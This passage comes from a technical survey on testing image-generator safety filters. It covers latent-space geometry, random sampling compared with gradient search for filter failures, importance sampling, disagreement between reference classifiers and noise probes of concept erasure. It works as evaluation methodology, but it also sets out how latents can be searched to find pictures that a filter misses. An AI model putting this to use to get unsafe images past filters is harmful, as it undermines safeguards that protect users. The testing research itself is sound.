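They also construct a case in which random noise works well. Two classes fill two half-balls with parallel flat faces, and the boundary runs midway between the faces. In high dimensions, almost all points of a half-ball lie very near its flat face. If a gap separates the faces, the chance that random noise changes a point's class shrinks towards zero as the dimension grows. If the faces touch, the chance stays above a fixed value in every dimension, because a typical point is then about as far from the boundary as the noise moves it perpendicular to the boundary. Random noise can therefore reveal instability around pictures that the filter only just passes or blocks.

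Their experiments used image classifiers. On three datasets they trained a separate network to distinguish each pair of classes, and for ImageNet they used two ready-made networks with 1,000 classes. They used a gradient-based attack to find a small change that altered a picture's class, and recorded the length of that change. Then they drew 2,000 random perturbations from balls with radii up to ten times that length and counted the pictures that changed class at least once. The table gives the results for test pictures. The figures for the other three datasets are medians over pairs of classes.

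| Dataset | Pictures the attack could change | Changed by random noise, 2 × attack length | 5 × | 10 × |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 41% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13% | 57% |
| German traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | not measured | not measured | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.1% | not measured | not measured | 1.4% |

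The last three columns count only pictures whose class the attack could change. Most of these pictures stayed in their class through 2,000 attempts each with random noise five times as long as a successful attack. The contrast is sharpest on ImageNet, which has by far the largest input, at 150,528 numbers per picture.

Yet these flips are much more common than the flat-boundary formula predicts. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 numbers per picture, noise of ten times the attack length should change the class of only about one picture in 30,000 over 2,000 draws, but it changed 41%. The attack may explain part of the gap, because it gives only an upper limit on the distance to the boundary. If the true distance were 63% of the attack length, the formula would predict about 41%. But for the 2.5% of ImageNet pictures that changed class under ResNet50, the boundary would have to be little more than a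 tenth of the attack length away, so it probably bends towards the original for some pictures. The formula captures the contrast between random and directed changes, but it isn't reliable for predicting flip rates.

### How flat real boundaries are

Flatness is a demanding assumption because it has to hold across the whole neighbourhood. Noise of length 12.8 moves the latent sideways by almost 12.8, and over that distance a boundary that was 0.5 away can come much closer or recede. Sutton and colleagues extend their result to boundaries that deviate from a plane with a limited slope. Once the slope can exceed 1, or 45°, the bound loses the part that shrinks as the dimension grows. It then guarantees little more than that noise can't cross a boundary farther away than the noise is long.

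For a gently curved boundary, the average curvature matters most, because a random direction has a small component along every direction in which the boundary bends. At radius *r*, the boundary comes closer by about κ*r*²/2, where κ is the average curvature, counted as positive where the boundary bends towards the original. With *r* = 12.8, an average curvature of 0.006 brings the boundary about 0.5 closer. A sphere with this curvature would have a radius of about 160 and look nearly flat on the scale of the neighbourhood. Such a slight bend can increase the share of samples that cross the boundary from one in millions to half, while a slight bend away from the original can make crossing practically impossible.

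Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured distance and curvature for CIFAR-10 classifiers. For each of 100 test images, they searched for the nearest point on the boundary, then for the nearest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. They also drew random directions within the subspace spanned by these and located the boundary along each by bisection. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions. In most cases, the boundary also stayed close between the directions they had found.

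This is evidence that wrongly classified points near a picture form wide regions rather than isolated pockets. Isotropic noise still rarely reaches these regions, because when noise is spread over all 3,072 numbers, the part that lies in a 50-dimensional subspace has only √(50/3072), or about 13%, of the total length.

The curvature measurements on 50 pictures partly support the flat-boundary formula. Paiton and colleagues found less curvature in random subspaces than in the subspaces their search had identified. Near the pictures, the boundaries of normally trained networks bent away on average, which would make random flips even rarer than the formula predicts. Adversarial training, in which a network also learns from pictures altered to fool it, made the boundaries flatter.

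This is hard to reconcile with the many flips that Sutton and colleagues saw at ten times the attack length. Curvature at the nearest boundary point may be a poor guide to the boundary's shape that far out, and noise of that length may also reach other classes. Both groups perturbed pixels, whereas in a latent-space test the noise first passes through the generator, so a boundary that is flat for the filter can be curved in latent space. Filter rules, such as the special-care rule in the old Stable Diffusion checker, can also make the boundary irregular. Results from pixel classifiers therefore can't establish how flat a filter's boundary is in latent space.

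### If only a few directions matter

Most of the 16,384 dimensions may have little effect on what a picture shows. If its content depends on only *k* directions, a tester needs to cover a neighbourhood of just *k* dimensions. This takes at least about 18 caps of 60° for *k* = 20, 1,300 for *k* = 50 and 1.8 million for *k* = 100.

*Determinism of Randomness* provides a theory for this reply. It treats generation as two steps, from the starting latent to the picture and from the picture to its meaning, represented by the output of an image encoder such as CLIP. The first step is locally reversible, so it discards nothing. The second is many-to-one, since many pictures have the same meaning. The paper assumes that only *k* directions around a typical latent change the meaning, where *k* is much smaller than *d*. It then proves that for small noise the change in meaning is roughly proportional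 to the part of the noise that lies in those *k* directions. The proportionality factor depends on the direction, and the error term grows with the square of the noise.

Isotropic noise explores such a subspace poorly because it spreads its length evenly over all dimensions. The part of a sample inside a *k*-dimensional subspace has a length of about *r*√(*k*/*d*), which is 1.0 for *r* = 12.8 and *k* = 100, although the neighbourhood extends to 12.8 in these hundred directions. Crossing a flat boundary 0.5 away in one of them still takes 3.5 million draws on average, however small *k* is.

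A low effective dimension helps only if the tester draws the noise inside the subspace. If all 12.8 units of the noise's length lie in the hundred directions, its component perpendicular to the boundary has a standard deviation of 1.28, and about one draw in three crosses the boundary. These neighbours are at the same Euclidean distance from the original as before, but the noise that affects their meaning is about 13 times as long, so the tester should expect more of the flips to be correct.

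The tester also has to know the subspace, and there is little evidence on its size. In one experiment, *Determinism of Randomness* estimated how many directions affect the meaning by probing six random ones. The estimate was close to six, the highest value the method could return. This shows that no single direction dominated, but not whether *k* is closer to 100 or 10,000.

Another experiment in the paper allows a rough check on *k*. It compared steps in the prompt-based steering direction with random steps of the same size. Across six image, video and 3D generators, the prompt-based steps changed the meaning 2.0 to 2.6 times as much. If the meaning depended equally on 100 of the 16,384 directions and on nothing else, a step inside that subspace should have about 13 times the effect of a random one. A ratio of 2.0 to 2.6 would instead correspond to about 2,500 to 4,200 directions, or 15%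 to 26% of the total. The true number could be lower, because the prompt-based direction may lie partly outside the subspace or the effect may level off for larger steps. Still, the measurement provides no evidence that *k* is near 100.

Even a reliable subspace of meaningful directions would help with only part of the test. A filter's decision can depend on details of the picture, or of one of the generator's internal arrays, that don't change the meaning. Erratic flips in that decision, like the blocking of the harmless variant of the boxers, involve little or no change in meaning. Noise confined to the meaningful directions can help find unsafe pictures that the filter misses, but it would leave out many of the directions in which erratic flips occur.

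### Failures close to almost every latent

Geometry allows failures to be both rare and close, so a small flip rate doesn't show that they are far away. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, demonstrated this with an artificial dataset. Its points lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to say which sphere a point belongs to. Every point therefore has a known correct label, and the researchers could sample exactly from the network's training distribution.

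They trained a network on 50 million points and tested it on 20 million new ones without finding an error. Then they started from random points and used gradients to search for errors, staying on the sphere so that the correct label never changed. On the inner sphere, the nearest error they found was on average 0.18 away, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. The same kind of search found no errors when the data had fewer than 100 dimensions.

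A simpler network in the paper shows how a sample that large can miss errors. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, so Gilmer and colleagues could tell from its 500 coefficients whether it made any errors. After training on a million points, well over half the coefficients were outside the range required for perfect accuracy, which means the boundary was in the wrong place along most axes. But a random point has a small component along every axis, so the deviations nearly always balanced out. The estimated error rate was no higher than 10⁻¹¹, and 20 million random points again produced no errors.

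Their theorem relates the size of an error set to its average distance from a random point on the sphere. For a given size, this distance is greatest when all the errors form a single cap. Most of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, whichever pole one chooses, so even a cap with 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator and comes close to most other points. On a sphere of radius 1, the average distance is at most of the order of Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√*d*, where *p* is the classifier's accuracy, *d* is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For an accuracy of 99%, this is about 0.10 in 500 dimensions and 0.018 in 16,384. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs. For every network whose error rate they could measure, the average distance was close to the theoretical maximum.

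They warn that the result may not carry over to natural data. For the MNIST handwritten digits, they constructed a hypothetical error set that contains 1% of the images, yet the average distance from an image to the set is 6.59. For a real network with a similar error rate, the average distance to an error was 1.3. The theoretical limit is much weaker for MNIST because the digits vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, whereas a sphere is the same in all directions.

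Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) raise a related objection to such theorems in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They compared the same pictures at several resolutions and found that each class occupies an exponentially shrinking share of the space of possible images as the resolution rises, whereas such theorems usually assume that the classes are spread much more widely. Attacks still became easier at higher resolutions. They leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

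This objection mostly doesn't apply to starting latents, because the pipeline draws them from an isotropic normal distribution. In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) prove bounds for this situation, in which a generator turns a normally distributed latent into a picture and a classifier labels the picture. The bounds hold for any classifier, including a safety filter, and they need no assumption about the generator's smoothness if we measure distance in latent space. The generator must be deterministic, so that each latent leads to one label.

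Suppose a filter blocks 1% of the pictures that a prompt produces across all starting latents. By the theorem, at least 94% of starting latents produce a picture that passes, yet lie within a distance of 4 of a latent whose picture the filter blocks. This distance is 3% of a latent's normal length and less than a third of the radius of 12.8. The underlying inequality applies to any set of latents, so it also covers the filter's errors. If the filter gives the wrong verdict for one starting latent in a million, at least 95% of all latents lie within 6.4 of such an error.

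The theorem also implies that, for a given block rate, a flat boundary in latent space keeps the blocked latents as far from the others as possible. With a block rate of 1%, a flat boundary is 2.33 away from an average latent. New seeds can be far better than near neighbours for finding out whether a prompt ever triggers the filter. In this example, a tester who draws starting latents from new seeds needs about 100 draws to see a blocked picture, while one who samples at radius 12.8 around an average original needs more than 10¹¹⁹, according to the bound of Sutton and colleagues.

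None of this necessarily applies to prompt embeddings. If they vary mostly in a few directions, as the MNIST digits do, errors could be both rare and far from most embeddings.

### How common failures are and whether any exist

Sutton and colleagues distinguish two meanings of stability. In the first, a classifier is stable at a point up to radius *r* if no perturbation of length *r* or less changes the class it assigns. The second, which is close to the (γ, σ)-stability of Bell and colleagues, requires only that a given share of random perturbations leave the class unchanged. A single counterexample disproves the first kind of stability but not the second, which can hold as long as counterexamples are rare under the chosen noise.

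Neighbourhood sampling estimates the second kind. A flip proves that the verdict is unstable in the first sense too, but the absence of flips is almost no evidence that it is stable in that sense. Even if the boundary is flat, 1,000 draws without a flip only rule out a boundary closer than about 0.27. The boundary could still be 0.3 or 0.5 away, well within the radius of 12.8.

Which kind of stability matters depends on who chooses the latent. An ordinary user gets a random latent, so a failure matters in proportion to how often it occurs. Someone who runs an open-weight generator can choose the latent, so even a single failure matters if they can find it.

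## Random draws compared with directed search

Someone looking for a system's failures can draw latents at random or use a directed search, in which each step depends on earlier results or on the system's gradients. Most experiments that compare the two approaches use classifiers that sort images or sounds into classes such as digits, traffic signs or spoken words. None of the systems tested below is a safety filter, and a failure means a wrong class, not a wrong decision to block or pass.

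The most common search method is projected gradient descent. The program calculates how a small change to each number in the latent would affect the classifier's scores, then takes a step that lowers the score of the correct class relative to the others. If the step leaves the permitted neighbourhood, the program moves the latent back to the nearest point inside. The tester needs access to the internals of both the generator and the classifier.

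### Random and worst-case noise

Buzhinsky and colleagues defined separate metrics for random and worst-case noise. Local latent noise accuracy is the share of an image's random neighbours that the classifier gets right. Latent adversarial generation accuracy is the share of generated images for which a gradient search within a set radius finds no error.

The experiments in a 2020 preprint used a separately trained generator for each class, so every generated image came with a label. They tested five small convolutional networks on each of three tasks. The table gives the results for the network with ordinary training.

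| Task | Numbers in the latent | Accuracy on fresh images | Search radius, relative to a latent's normal length | Images with an error within the radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 64 | 98.4% | 30% | 57.3% |
| Faces, male or female | 511 | 98.2% | 10% | 85.3% |
| Bedrooms or churches | 511 | 98.9% | 10% | 75.7% |

The random noise preserves the distribution of latents, so the face classifier should get about 98% of the neighbours right at any radius, averaged over many originals. At the noise setting in the table (ε = 0.5), the random part of the change is about 4.5 times as long as the search radius for faces. Within that smaller radius, the directed search still found an error for 85% of the faces.

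Sampling with random noise estimates how often the classifier fails near a given image, which directed search cannot do. In one case, the classifier got an image wrong but classified 82.5% of its random neighbours correctly, so the error was not typical of that neighbourhood.

The search may have missed some errors, so the true shares in the last column may be higher. But some of the errors it found may not be real mistakes. Roughly half of the smallest changes it found for faces left visible artefacts, and the researchers took the generator's class as the correct label without asking people to check the altered faces.

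Training on noisy pixels made the face classifier about 3.5 times as hard to fool with changes to pixels, but it did not help against this search. The average latent change needed to cause an error was 6.4% of a latent's normal length, slightly less than the 6.9% for the ordinary network. With five networks per task, this is weak evidence of a general pattern, but a classifier hardened against pixel noise may not be robust in latent space.

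### What a search costs

Speth, Jasper and colleagues compared search with random sampling more directly in *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search*. They generated traffic signs with a conditional variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a small latent, in this case 16 numbers, and rebuilds it for a given class. For the random baseline, they drew each number uniformly between −1 and 1. The search started from such a draw and took 20 gradient steps, keeping each number within 0.5 of its starting value.

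Both methods produced the same number of finished test images, but the search ran the classifier 21 times for each one. The last column divides the search's failure share by 21.

| Classifier | Failures, random | Failures, search | Ratio | Search failures per 100 classifier runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, plain network | 7.78% | 75.87% | 10 | 3.6 |
| Traffic signs, spatial transformer | 1.74% | 44.17% | 25 | 2.1 |
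| Digits, plain network | 0.21% | 14.73% | 70 | 0.7 |
| Digits, SpinalNet | 0.32% | 23.86% | 75 | 1.1 |

The reported advantage of up to 75 times for directed search therefore holds per finished image. Per classifier run, random sampling found about twice as many failures as the search on the first network, while the search found 3 to 4 times as many on the digits. Calculating a gradient usually takes about twice as long as running the network forward. If we count that time too, the search has almost no advantage on the digits and does much worse than random sampling on both traffic-sign networks.

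A search that needs 21 runs per image can't beat random sampling on this measure if more than 1 in 21 random images fail, because its success rate can't exceed 100%. The search becomes worthwhile when failures are rare or when the tester needs to know about one particular neighbourhood.

In the parameter study by Speth and colleagues, the autoencoder produces a typical sign for each of the 43 classes at the centre of the latent space, and the plain network classified all 43 correctly. When they drew latents at random from a box extending 0.5 in each direction from the centre, 2.15% of the images failed, which is an estimate of how much of the box fails. When they searched the same box, starting from the centre, they found at least one failure for 28 of the 43 classes.

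In 16 dimensions, a few hundred random draws can find failures that occupy 2% of the box. The theorem on random perturbations concerns much larger spaces, where failures can occupy far too small a share for random sampling to find them. None of these experiments measured how much directed search helps in a space of 16,384 dimensions.

### Failures that people accept as valid

Speth and colleagues also relied on the generator for their labels. A search rewards any image that the classifier gets wrong, even if it no longer shows the intended object, so some of the failures it finds may be spurious.

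Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, had people check the images. Their generator, StyleGAN2, belongs to a family of image generators that predates current diffusion models. It first converts the random latent into a second latent *w*, and a setting called truncation pulls *w* towards its average *w̄*:

*w′* = *w̄* + ψ(*w* − *w̄*)

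At ψ = 1 the latent is unchanged, and at ψ = 0.6 it moves 40% of the way to the average. Lower values usually give more realistic but less varied images.

The researchers used two search methods. Style mixing blends the latent with one from a rival class and uses bisection to find the smallest blend that changes the classifier's prediction. First-flip lowers ψ step by step until the prediction changes. For each setting, they collected 25 images that changed the prediction, and two people judged whether each image was still a valid example of its original class.

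The tested classifiers were small convolutional networks for handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion MNIST), and a ResNet-18 for small photographs (CIFAR-10). Each cell gives the number of images accepted out of 25, the number of starting latents used, and the average LPIPS distance between the accepted images, which measures their diversity.

| Method | Digits | Clothing | Photographs |
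|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing, no truncation | 11 / 504 / 0.194 | 23 / 431 / 0.240 | 13 / 275 / 0.424 |
| Mixing, ψ = 0.6 | 20 / 455 / 0.152 | 24 / 392 / 0.166 | 17 / 158 / 0.383 |
| Mixing, ψ = 0.5 | 17 / 448 / 0.143 | 25 / 526 / 0.170 | 16 / 118 / 0.338 |
| Mixing, adaptive ψ | 15 / 161 / 0.252 | 22 / 169 / 0.214 | 13 / 255 / 0.421 |
| First-flip | 19 / 499 / 0.156 | 25 / 93 / 0.227 | 16 / 266 / 0.386 |

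Without truncation, the two judges rejected 14 of the 25 apparent failures on digits. With truncation at ψ = 0.6, they rejected five, but the accepted images were less varied. The adaptive version lowers ψ for each latent only as far as needed to produce a usable image. It needed far fewer starting latents on digits and clothing, but helped little on photographs. With 25 images per setting, a difference such as 13 against 17 could easily be due to chance.

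The clothing results contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that mixing detects more faults than truncation alone. First-flip produced about 27 accepted failures per 100 starting latents, against 13 for the best mixing method. Merabishvili and colleagues define "fault rate" as the share of valid images that the classifier gets wrong, but the fault rates in their results are accepted failures per starting latent.

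*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model, which is closer to the generators used with safety filters. Its method, HyNeA, keeps the model's weights fixed and attaches a trainable copy of some of its layers. For each test image, HyNeA adjusts the copy until the tested classifier or object detector fails. The gradients pass back through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory.

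The method reportedly finds 20% to 100% more relevant failures than earlier generative methods at a similar running time, and human raters found its images more realistic. Because it changes the denoising process instead of the starting latent, a failure it finds has no radius in latent space and can't be used to tell how close the nearest failing latent is.

### Checking every neighbour

Researchers can count every failure in a small discrete neighbourhood, but they don't know how many a search of a continuous latent space has missed. Dikmen (2026), in *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier*, tested a spiking network, whose artificial neurons communicate in discrete pulses. The network sorts recordings into 35 spoken commands and has no generator or latent space.

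The model's input is a table of sound events, with 140 features and time bins of 5 milliseconds. A neighbour is a copy of a recording's table with one event moved to the previous or next time bin. Dikmen ran all 725,070 neighbours of 100 recordings through the model. Each recording had between 3,633 and 12,014 neighbours.

Average accuracy rose slightly, from 84.00% on the originals to 84.54% on the neighbours, because more moves corrected a wrong answer than spoiled a correct one. But 13 of the 84 recordings that the network had classified correctly had at least one harmful neighbour, and five of those recordings accounted for 93% of all harmful moves. A good average over many neighbourhoods can therefore hide failures concentrated in a few of them.

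From the full record, Dikmen could calculate how many of the 13 vulnerable recordings each method would find with a limited number of classifier runs. The figures for random draws are expected values.

| Choice of moves to test | 840 runs | 8,400 runs | 84,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves, all 84 recordings | 3.7 | 7.6 | 10.3 |
| Random moves, 21 recordings with the lowest margins | 6.0 | 9.4 | 11.1 |
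| Gradient ranking of moves, all 84 recordings | 4 | 7 | 11 |

The margin is the gap between the scores of the top two classes, so the second method concentrates on recordings where the network's decision was closest. A small margin was a good guide to vulnerability for 12 of the 13 vulnerable recordings. The other ranked only 44th of 84 and never received a run. Only one of its 6,941 moves was harmful, and a random sample of 100 moves has a 1.4% chance of including it.

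The gradient method uses one gradient calculation to estimate how much each move would help the second-placed class. It ranked that single harmful move 781st, so it found it with 1,000 runs per recording. But in two other recordings, the first harmful move ranked 4,509th and 5,612th. Finding all 13 vulnerable recordings with this ranking would take 461,380 runs, or 73% of the full count. Two rankings that considered all 34 rival classes did not reduce this number.

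The gradients were less useful here than in the autoencoder experiment, possibly because a spiking neuron either fires or doesn't, so its output has no ordinary derivative and the calculation uses a smooth substitute. The method also ranked the moves only once, whereas the other search recalculated the gradient after each step. Dikmen designed the comparison after seeing the results of the full count, so the low-margin method's success on these recordings may not carry over to new ones.

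The audit also uncovered a source of false flips. When Dikmen processed recordings in batches of 256 and reversed their order, 531 of 9,981 labels changed because a fault in the network's code let recordings in a batch influence one another. A tester who runs neighbours in batches should check that the original gets the same verdict in different batches and positions.

### Why a search does not give a failure rate

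The share of failures in a directed search depends on how hard the tester searches. When Speth and colleagues varied the permitted change and the number of steps on the plain traffic-sign network, that share ranged from 47% to 97%. About 8% of random latents failed on the same network.

A directed search can't establish that the failure rate is low, because it may find nothing simply because the search method was too weak. Random draws that produce no failures still give an upper bound on the rate, though for rare failures that bound may be thousands of times higher than the true rate. A tester who needs both concrete failures and a rate can run a search and a random sample separately and report both results.

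### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates a rare failure rate by drawing more often from regions where failures are likely, then correcting for the excess. The correction weights each draw by its probability under the original noise divided by its probability under the new sampling rule.

Suppose 0.1% of draws under the original noise land in a region of the neighbourhood where the filter's verdict flips for one point in five, and no verdict flips elsewhere. The true flip rate is 0.02%. In 1,000 ordinary draws, the tester would expect one point from the region and would probably see no flips. If the tester instead takes 500 draws from the region and 500 from the rest, and sees 100 flips, the raw flip rate is 10%. But each draw from the region was 500 times as likely as under the original noise, so its weight is 1/500. The weighted estimate is 100 × (1/500) / 1,000, or 0.02%.

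The method can give a badly wrong estimate if the tester has overlooked another source of flips. Suppose that one verdict in 2,000 also flips in the rest of the neighbourhood, which raises the true rate to 0.07%. There is a 78% chance that the 500 draws from the rest would include no such flip, and the estimate would then stay near 0.02%. If one did appear, its weight of almost 2 would add 0.2 percentage points to the estimate, ten times the contribution of the region.

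A tester can centre new random noise on a failure found by a directed search, and the weights for the resulting samples are easy to calculate. The search's own failures can't simply be reweighted, because the tester doesn't know how likely the search was to end at each point.

In the earlier example of a flat boundary 0.5 away, noise of length 12.8 crosses it once in 3.5 million draws. If the tester shifts the centre of the noise to the nearest point on the boundary, half the draws cross. After reweighting to correct for the shift, 1,000 draws estimate the original rate with a standard error of about 8% of that rate. Ordinary sampling would need about 600 million draws for the same precision.

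This works in 16,384 dimensions because the tester shifts the noise along only one direction. Small changes in every dimension are much more damaging. If the tester widens the noise by 3% in all of them, the weights become so uneven that it takes hundreds of billions of the new draws to match one ordinary draw. Good sampling rules are also harder to choose when the boundary is curved or there are several separate failure regions.

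### Extrapolating from scores

A tester can also use the scores that determine the verdicts. Suppose a filter blocks images that score above zero, and 100 neighbours all pass, with an average score of −0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The threshold is then five standard deviations above the average. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about one neighbour in 3.5 million would be blocked.

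The result depends heavily on the assumed distribution. A Student's t-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom has a similar bell shape but produces extreme values more often. With the same average and standard deviation, it gives a rate of about one in 8,700. A sample of 100 scores is often too small to tell the two distributions apart. Rules that add a fixed amount to some scores, as in the old Stable Diffusion checker, can also cause blocks that can't be predicted from the scores of ordinary neighbours.

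In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center compared two ways to estimate how often inputs drawn from a specified distribution would lead a small language model to choose a particular rare token. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects the estimate for the bias this search introduces. Extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's logits, the scores the model uses to choose a token. Importance sampling gave better estimates than extrapolation, and both beat plain random sampling.

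They tested neither image generators nor safety filters, and their inputs were sequences of tokens rather than continuous latents, so the ranking may not hold for a filter. The methods' requirements carry over more easily. In a neighbourhood test, the tester chooses the noise, so the input distribution is fully specified. Extrapolation also needs the filter's scores, and gradient search needs access to the internals of both the filter and the generator, so a tester who sees only whether a request was blocked can use neither.

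## Experiments with image generators

The simplest way to vary an image generator's noise is to keep the prompt and change the seed. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) did this in *No Safe Dose*, a study of training data. They trained versions of the generator PRX-1.2B on image collections containing between 0% and 9.6% unsafe pictures, then gave each version 10,000 test prompts, 9,000 of them designed to elicit unsafe images. LlavaGuard, a vision-language model that recognises unsafe images, labelled the output. Even the version trained on no pictures that LlavaGuard labelled unsafe produced unsafe pictures for 16.6% of the prompts.

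They then took 256 of the prompts and had this version generate 16 pictures per prompt, each from a different seed. For 57% of the prompts, none of the 16 pictures was unsafe, for 40% some were, and for 2% all were. Whether a prompt leads to an unsafe picture therefore often depends on the starting noise. The experiment used no filter, so it measures the generator's unsafe rate but not a miss rate or a flip rate.

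### One picture per prompt

The main test in *No Safe Dose* and the comparison of InGuard with an outer guardrail both used one picture per prompt, which is enough to estimate an average. In the seed experiment, 15.58% of the 4,096 pictures were unsafe, so a test with one picture per prompt would typically find about 16% of the prompts unsafe. But more than 40% of the prompts gave at least one unsafe picture in 16 attempts.

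If 2% of the prompts always fail, the 40% with mixed results must fail about a third of the time on average to produce the overall failure rate. A prompt with that failure rate passes a one-picture test two times out of three, but a user who asks for four pictures has an 80% chance of getting at least one that is unsafe. Some defences allow for this variation by perturbing the prompt or the latent and basing the decision on several versions.

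Testing a prompt with 16 seeds can also miss occasional failures. A prompt that gives an unsafe picture 5% of the time has a 44% chance of giving none in 16 attempts, so the 57% that gave none probably include some that occasionally would. For any one prompt in that 57%, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the unsafe rate is 17%.

### Seeds and neighbours

The 16 seeds give starting latents drawn from the full prior distribution, not from a small neighbourhood. A mixed result shows that the same prompt has both safe and unsafe latents, but these may be far apart.

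Suppose a third of Stable Diffusion's starting latents lead to an unsafe picture for some prompt, and a flat boundary separates them from the rest. For a latent 0.27 from the boundary, 1,000 neighbours at radius 12.8 have a 95% chance of showing a change. Only about one latent in five is that close, so most neighbourhoods would look entirely safe or entirely unsafe. If small safe and unsafe regions instead alternate throughout the latent space, nearly every neighbourhood would be mixed. Sixteen fresh seeds would give similar counts of unsafe pictures in both cases.

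Some evidence suggests that a generator's failures form regions in latent space. In *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-Guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search*, Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues (2023) studied missing and distorted objects, not safety, in generators that are now old. They used gradients to find a latent for which a prompt such as "A photo of a cat" gives a distorted picture or no cat. They then gradually widened the range allowed for each number in that latent to find the edges of the failure region. They report that the distorted pictures come from connected regions in which any sample gives a similar distortion.

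For pictures without the requested object, they compared the size of these regions with the failure rate under random seeds. The normalised size was 0.024 and the failure rate 2.7% for Stable Diffusion 2.1, 0.037 and 9.2% for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and 0.060 and 50.5% for GLIDE, an early OpenAI model. Three generators are too few to establish a relationship, and nobody can check more than a tiny part of a region with so many dimensions. If unsafe pictures behave the same way, however, a tester who starts from one should find many unsafe neighbours, while a tester who starts from a typical safe picture may find none.

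### Which reference decides what is unsafe

These unsafe rates depend on which classifier labels the pictures. Friedrich and colleagues had three more classifiers label the output of each version and all 7.94 million synthetic training images. The last column below is for the version trained on 0% unsafe pictures. The overlap in the third column is calculated from the published totals.

| Classifier | Training images called unsafe | Share of LlavaGuard's unsafe training images also called unsafe | Generated pictures called unsafe |
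|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 1.21% | – | 16.6% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 1.72% | about 44% | 19.3% |
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | 2.43% | about 29% | 9.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 12.76% | about 34% | 9.2% |

The published figures show much closer agreement than this. Of the training images that LlavaGuard labelled safe, ShieldGemma also labelled 98.8% safe, the Stable Diffusion checker 97.9% and Llama Guard 87.5%. But most of these images are harmless by any standard, so classifiers can agree on nearly all of them and still disagree on most unsafe images.

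The classifiers also differ in more than strictness. Llama Guard flagged ten times as many training images as LlavaGuard, but only about half as many generated pictures. The shares flagged by the four classifiers were closer on 1.5 million real photographs, ranging from 0.9% to 3.4%. A neighbourhood test has to label generated pictures, so it can't rely on agreement measured on photographs.

A filter's measured miss rate can depend on which classifier serves as the reference, even when the pictures and the filter's verdicts stay the same. Here the filter under test is the Stable Diffusion checker, which flags 9.2% of the generated pictures. With LlavaGuard as the reference, 16.6% are unsafe, so the checker misses at least 45% of them even if it flags no harmless picture. With ShieldGemma as the reference, it misses at least 52%. Llama Guard also classifies 9.2% as unsafe, so against that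 reference the miss rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, depending on how many of the same pictures the two flag.

The miss rate also depends on what content the reference counts as unsafe. *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) reports the share of Stable Diffusion 1.4 pictures that are unsafe with and without the same checker. The last column below divides the share with the checker by the share without it. This ratio equals the miss rate if both runs produced the same pictures before filtering and the reference counts every blocked picture as safe.

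| Category | Unsafe without checker | Unsafe with checker | Share that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 23% | 8% | 35% |
| Harassment | 20% | 15% | 75% |
| Hate | 23% | 18% | 78% |
| Shocking | 37% | 31% | 84% |
| Violence | 32% | 28% | 88% |
| Self-harm | 27% | 24% | 89% |
| Illegal activity | 23% | 22% | 96% |
| Overall | 27% | 21% | 78% |

Rando and colleagues had already found that the checker targets sexual content and ignores violence. The 35% and 78% figures can therefore both be correct, since the first is relevant to testing whether the checker does its intended job and the second to testing whether it keeps unsafe pictures from users.

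Comparisons between generators depend less on the reference. All four classifiers flagged the fewest pictures as unsafe in the version trained on 0% unsafe images, more in the 1.2% version and the most in the 5% version. Very low rates are hard to interpret. Across all versions, LlavaGuard labelled between 0.5% and 1.5% of the pictures from harmless prompts unsafe, which Friedrich and colleagues attribute to classifier noise. In a neighbourhood with a measured unsafe rate of 1%, every unsafe label might therefore be an error.

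Labels become even less reliable when a search optimises against them. Liu and colleagues ran a standard gradient search in the latent space of Stable Diffusion 2.1. Their classifiers labelled 64.3% of the runs as successful, but human raters labelled only 12.5% as successful. For their own method, the figures were 100% and 80.7%. Part of the improvement came from adding a classifier trained only on the outlines of objects, which is harder to fool with changes in texture. In an ablation with 40 repetitions, this addition raised the share of genuine failures from 32.5% to 77.5%.

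### Noise during denoising

A tester can also add noise while the generator is forming the picture. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* to test whether concept erasure removes a concept from a generator or only steers the generator away from it. They used seven methods to erase ten objects, such as a church and a parachute, and three artists' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tried to make each concept reappear.

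Their noise-based probe changes the sampler. At each step, a sampler with random noise computes

new latent = √α × (forecast of the clean latent) + √(1 − α − σ²) × (predicted noise) + σ × (fresh noise)

Here α sets how much of the clean picture the latent should contain after the step, and σ controls the fresh noise. The squares of the two noise weights add up to 1 − α, which is the noise level the network expects next. The probe replaces σ² with ησ² under the root and σ with ησ in the last term, where η is at least 1. As long as the number under the root stays positive, the squares then add up to

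1 − α + η(η − 1)σ²

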